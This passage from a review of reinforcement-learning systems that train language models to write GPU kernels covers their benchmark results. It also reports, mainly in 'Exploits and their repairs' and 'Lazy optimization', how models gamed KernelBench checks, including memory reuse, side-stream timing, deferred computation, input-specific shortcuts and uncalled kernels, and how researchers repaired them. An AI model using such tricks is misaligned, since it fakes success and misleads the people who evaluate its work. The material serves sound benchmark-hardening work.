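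On 100 tasks kept out of training, the share with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting unsolved tasks as 0. These figures use the best kernel from 16 rollouts of eight attempts each. The average speedup for a single rollout was 0.40. A version trained on single attempts solved as many tasks and beat PyTorch on just as many (a fast₁ of 43%), but its average speedup was 0.85. Training over several attempts seems to have made the best kernels faster without beating PyTorch on more tasks. Kevin outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini, which reached 0.78, though newer models have since replaced it.

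*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts two earlier kernels for the same task in the prompt, along with their speedups. The policy compares them before writing a new one, and GRPO then updates the policy as usual. Without this comparison, the mean speedup fell from 3.12 to 2.41, but the median fell only from 1.42 to 1.33. The fastest kernel, with a speedup of 120, adds almost 0.5 to the mean. The researchers also appear to have trained on the 250 tasks they report, so the results are weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

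In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton, a higher-level language for GPU code. The models first learned from 8,000 GPT-5 sessions of five attempts each. During reinforcement learning, the trainer compared each attempt only with attempts at the same position in other rollouts, which avoids Kevin's bias toward early attempts.

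With three attempts, 25.6% of the 14-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel model's Level 2 kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, slightly below the 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the same number of attempts. Allowing more attempts raised Dr. Kernel's figure to 31.6%, and choosing the best attempt for each kernel raised it to 47.8%. The paper compares these figures with the other two models' three-attempt results. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced.

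Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained a much stronger model at the company Makora. Their reward for a correct kernel with speedup $S$ over torch.compile is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-0.8)}}$$

A very slow correct kernel earns a reward of about 0.31, one that matches the compiler's speed earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77. More than half of the reward for matching the compiler comes from correctness alone. The results fit this emphasis on correctness. With one attempt, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the share faster than the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The geometric mean speedup of the correct kernels rose from 0.73 to 0.81, still below 1. Makora's agent, which searches over many kernels, reached 2.12, but that figure reflects the search as well as the training.

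### Exploits and their repairs

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used existing language models to write kernels and improve them through evolutionary search. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check.

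Sakana AI confirmed that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized and promised to revise its paper and results. A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduced stricter test software and gave examples of kernels that pass KernelBench with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

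Later researchers have continued to screen Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) selected the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 tasks, skipping any that gamed the test or only called PyTorch.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes how a program that does nothing can pass verification. The verifier reads the program's output from memory that still holds the reference program's answer. Overwriting that memory before each run would remove the answer.

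Kevin reports that a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference or wrapped it in code that looked new. The paper fixed this by giving a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also excludes sensible programs that contain one new kernel and use the library for the rest.

A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's timer recorded the start and end on the main stream only, so a program that moved 10 milliseconds of work to another stream and left 0.5 on the main one could be timed at 0.5 milliseconds. Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 kernels from an early version of CUDA-L1, which had an apparent average speedup of 18x. They changed the timer to wait for every stream before recording the end, and added other safeguards. They now report an average speedup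 of 3.12x.

Some programs never compute their output, or compute it only after the timer has stopped. In another CUDA-L1 exploit, which GitHub users discovered, the program returned an object that only stored the inputs, and the multiplication happened later, when the checker compared the outputs. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary array that already has memory allocated on the right GPU.

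GPT-5.5 found a shortcut for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so returning the input unchanged gave the right answer and a 374-fold speedup. Its program used this shortcut only when the input had the test's dimensions and ran a real kernel otherwise, so testing other sizes would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues caught it by also testing the inputs with their signs reversed, multiplied by 3 and multiplied by 0.01.

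For three Level 2 tasks, the correct output is always zero, so a program that just returns zeros is right for every input and can be 30 to 200 times as fast. No hidden test can reject such a program, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

A program can define a kernel without using it. AutoTriton, an earlier system, gave no reward to code without a Triton kernel, but Liu and colleagues still found gaming in about 10% of its Level 1 programs, some of which contained a kernel but never called it. Tehrani and colleagues therefore trace the code from its entry point and require a path to at least one kernel. This check doesn't catch a kernel call behind a condition that is never true, because the path exists in the code even though the program never takes it.

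KernelGym, the test environment that Liu and colleagues built for Dr. Kernel, records which kernels run and marks a program wrong if none do. Without this check, training stopped improving the model after about 50 steps. But a kernel can run without doing anything useful, for example by adding zero to every number. Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge to look for such cases, though it may miss some.

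A GPU's physical limits can expose exploits nobody anticipated. The Stanford lab calculates that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second in the format used, so any kernel that finishes in less than about 0.14 milliseconds must be skipping work. The ReLU shortcut would fail a similar check. Reading and writing its 1.6 billion numbers takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used, so a 374-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took at least a second.

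Some large speedups are legitimate, however. One CUDA-L1 task multiplies a matrix by another that is zero except on its diagonal. The reference code does the full multiplication, while CUDA-L1's code only scales each row, which is always correct and 64 times as fast. A programmer who had already written the efficient version would gain little from CUDA-L1 here.

### Lazy optimization

A kernel can also pass every check yet have little effect on the program's speed. Liu and colleagues call it "lazy optimization" when a program replaces a trivial step and leaves the slow ones to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. A better program for the same task fused several operations and spent 86.15% of its time in new kernels. *Kevin* describes the same behavior on Level 2, where the model fused simple operations such as ReLU and left the convolutions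 unchanged.

Lazy programs are attractive because they are likely to be correct and may still just beat PyTorch, even though removing all of a step that takes 1% of the runtime gives a speedup of only 1.01. In Dr. Kernel's training, fast₁ kept rising, but the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast plateaued after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, so they discarded samples to which the generation and training software assigned noticeably different probabilities. This made training steadier but did not raise the plateau.

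They then added the new kernels' share of GPU time to the reward:

$$R = 1 + \min(S, 3) + \frac{T_{\text{new kernels}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

for a correct program, and 0 for a wrong one. A lazy program with a speedup of 1 gets 2.00. A fused program with a speedup of 1.3 and a share of 86% gets 3.16, compared with 2.30 without the last term. Liu and colleagues argue that speedup still dominates the reward, but that is not always so. A program that runs only half as fast as PyTorch and spends all its time in new kernels gets 2.50, more than the lazy one. This may help a policy practice on the difficult parts, but it can reward a slowdown.

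The trainer also filters samples by the share of their GPU time spent in new kernels. It drops samples below 30%, keeps all those above 40%, and keeps those in between with a probability that rises with the share. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but most gains remained modest. On Level 2, 49.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 7.4% were 1.5 times as fast and 2.1% were twice as fast.

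### From the benchmark to real workloads

A speedup means little if the baseline is slower than what people use. KernelBench leaves off TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs with a small loss of precision. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues evaluated seven models with TF32 turned on for the baseline and their hidden tests added. The geometric mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, though the model still beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks. Newer models may do better. These models also had five independent attempts with no feedback, whereas CUDA Agent could test and revise its kernels over many turns.

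Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new baseline penalizes programs that leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. It may be too harsh on them, since some may have run without the faster setting. In one task, GPT-5.5's program took almost five times as long as the baseline, although the paper's breakdown of the runtime suggests that fusion should have saved a little time. The comparison is fairer with BF16, a shorter number format that uses the fast hardware by default. With BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on Level 2.

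Compilers achieve many of the same speedups as a trained model. When the baseline changed from ordinary PyTorch to torch.compile, the share of Dr. Kernel's Level 2 kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%, so the drop is not specific to the trained model. CUDA-L1's median speedup was higher over torch.compile, at 1.72, than over ordinary PyTorch, but compiled code can be slower than ordinary PyTorch on small tasks. CUDA-L1's median speedup over CUDA Graphs, which reduce the delay in starting kernels, was 1.20.

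That delay and Python's start-up time make up a larger share of the measured time when inputs are small, so the Stanford lab enlarged the ReLU task, which raised its running time from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7. Even with larger inputs, each result applies to only one set of dimensions, and Kevin's developers claim accuracy only for those dimensions on the H200 GPUs they used.

Results carry over better between GPUs, at least on average. Li and colleagues optimized CUDA-L1's kernels for an A100 and ran them on four other GPU models. The mean speedup on those ranged from 2.38× to 3.85×, compared with 3.12× on the A100, but the median fell from 1.42× to between 1.18× and 1.34×.

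Real use may also require more precision than the benchmark does. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. It passed the standard test, but when the inputs were three times as large, its error reached 0.236, above the tolerance of 0.001. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to bring it closer to production requirements.

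A speed reward also ignores memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's kernels increased peak memory use. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of Level 1 tasks but on only 36% of Level 3 tasks, which are full networks. A faster kernel that needs more memory may not run on a GPU whose memory is nearly full.
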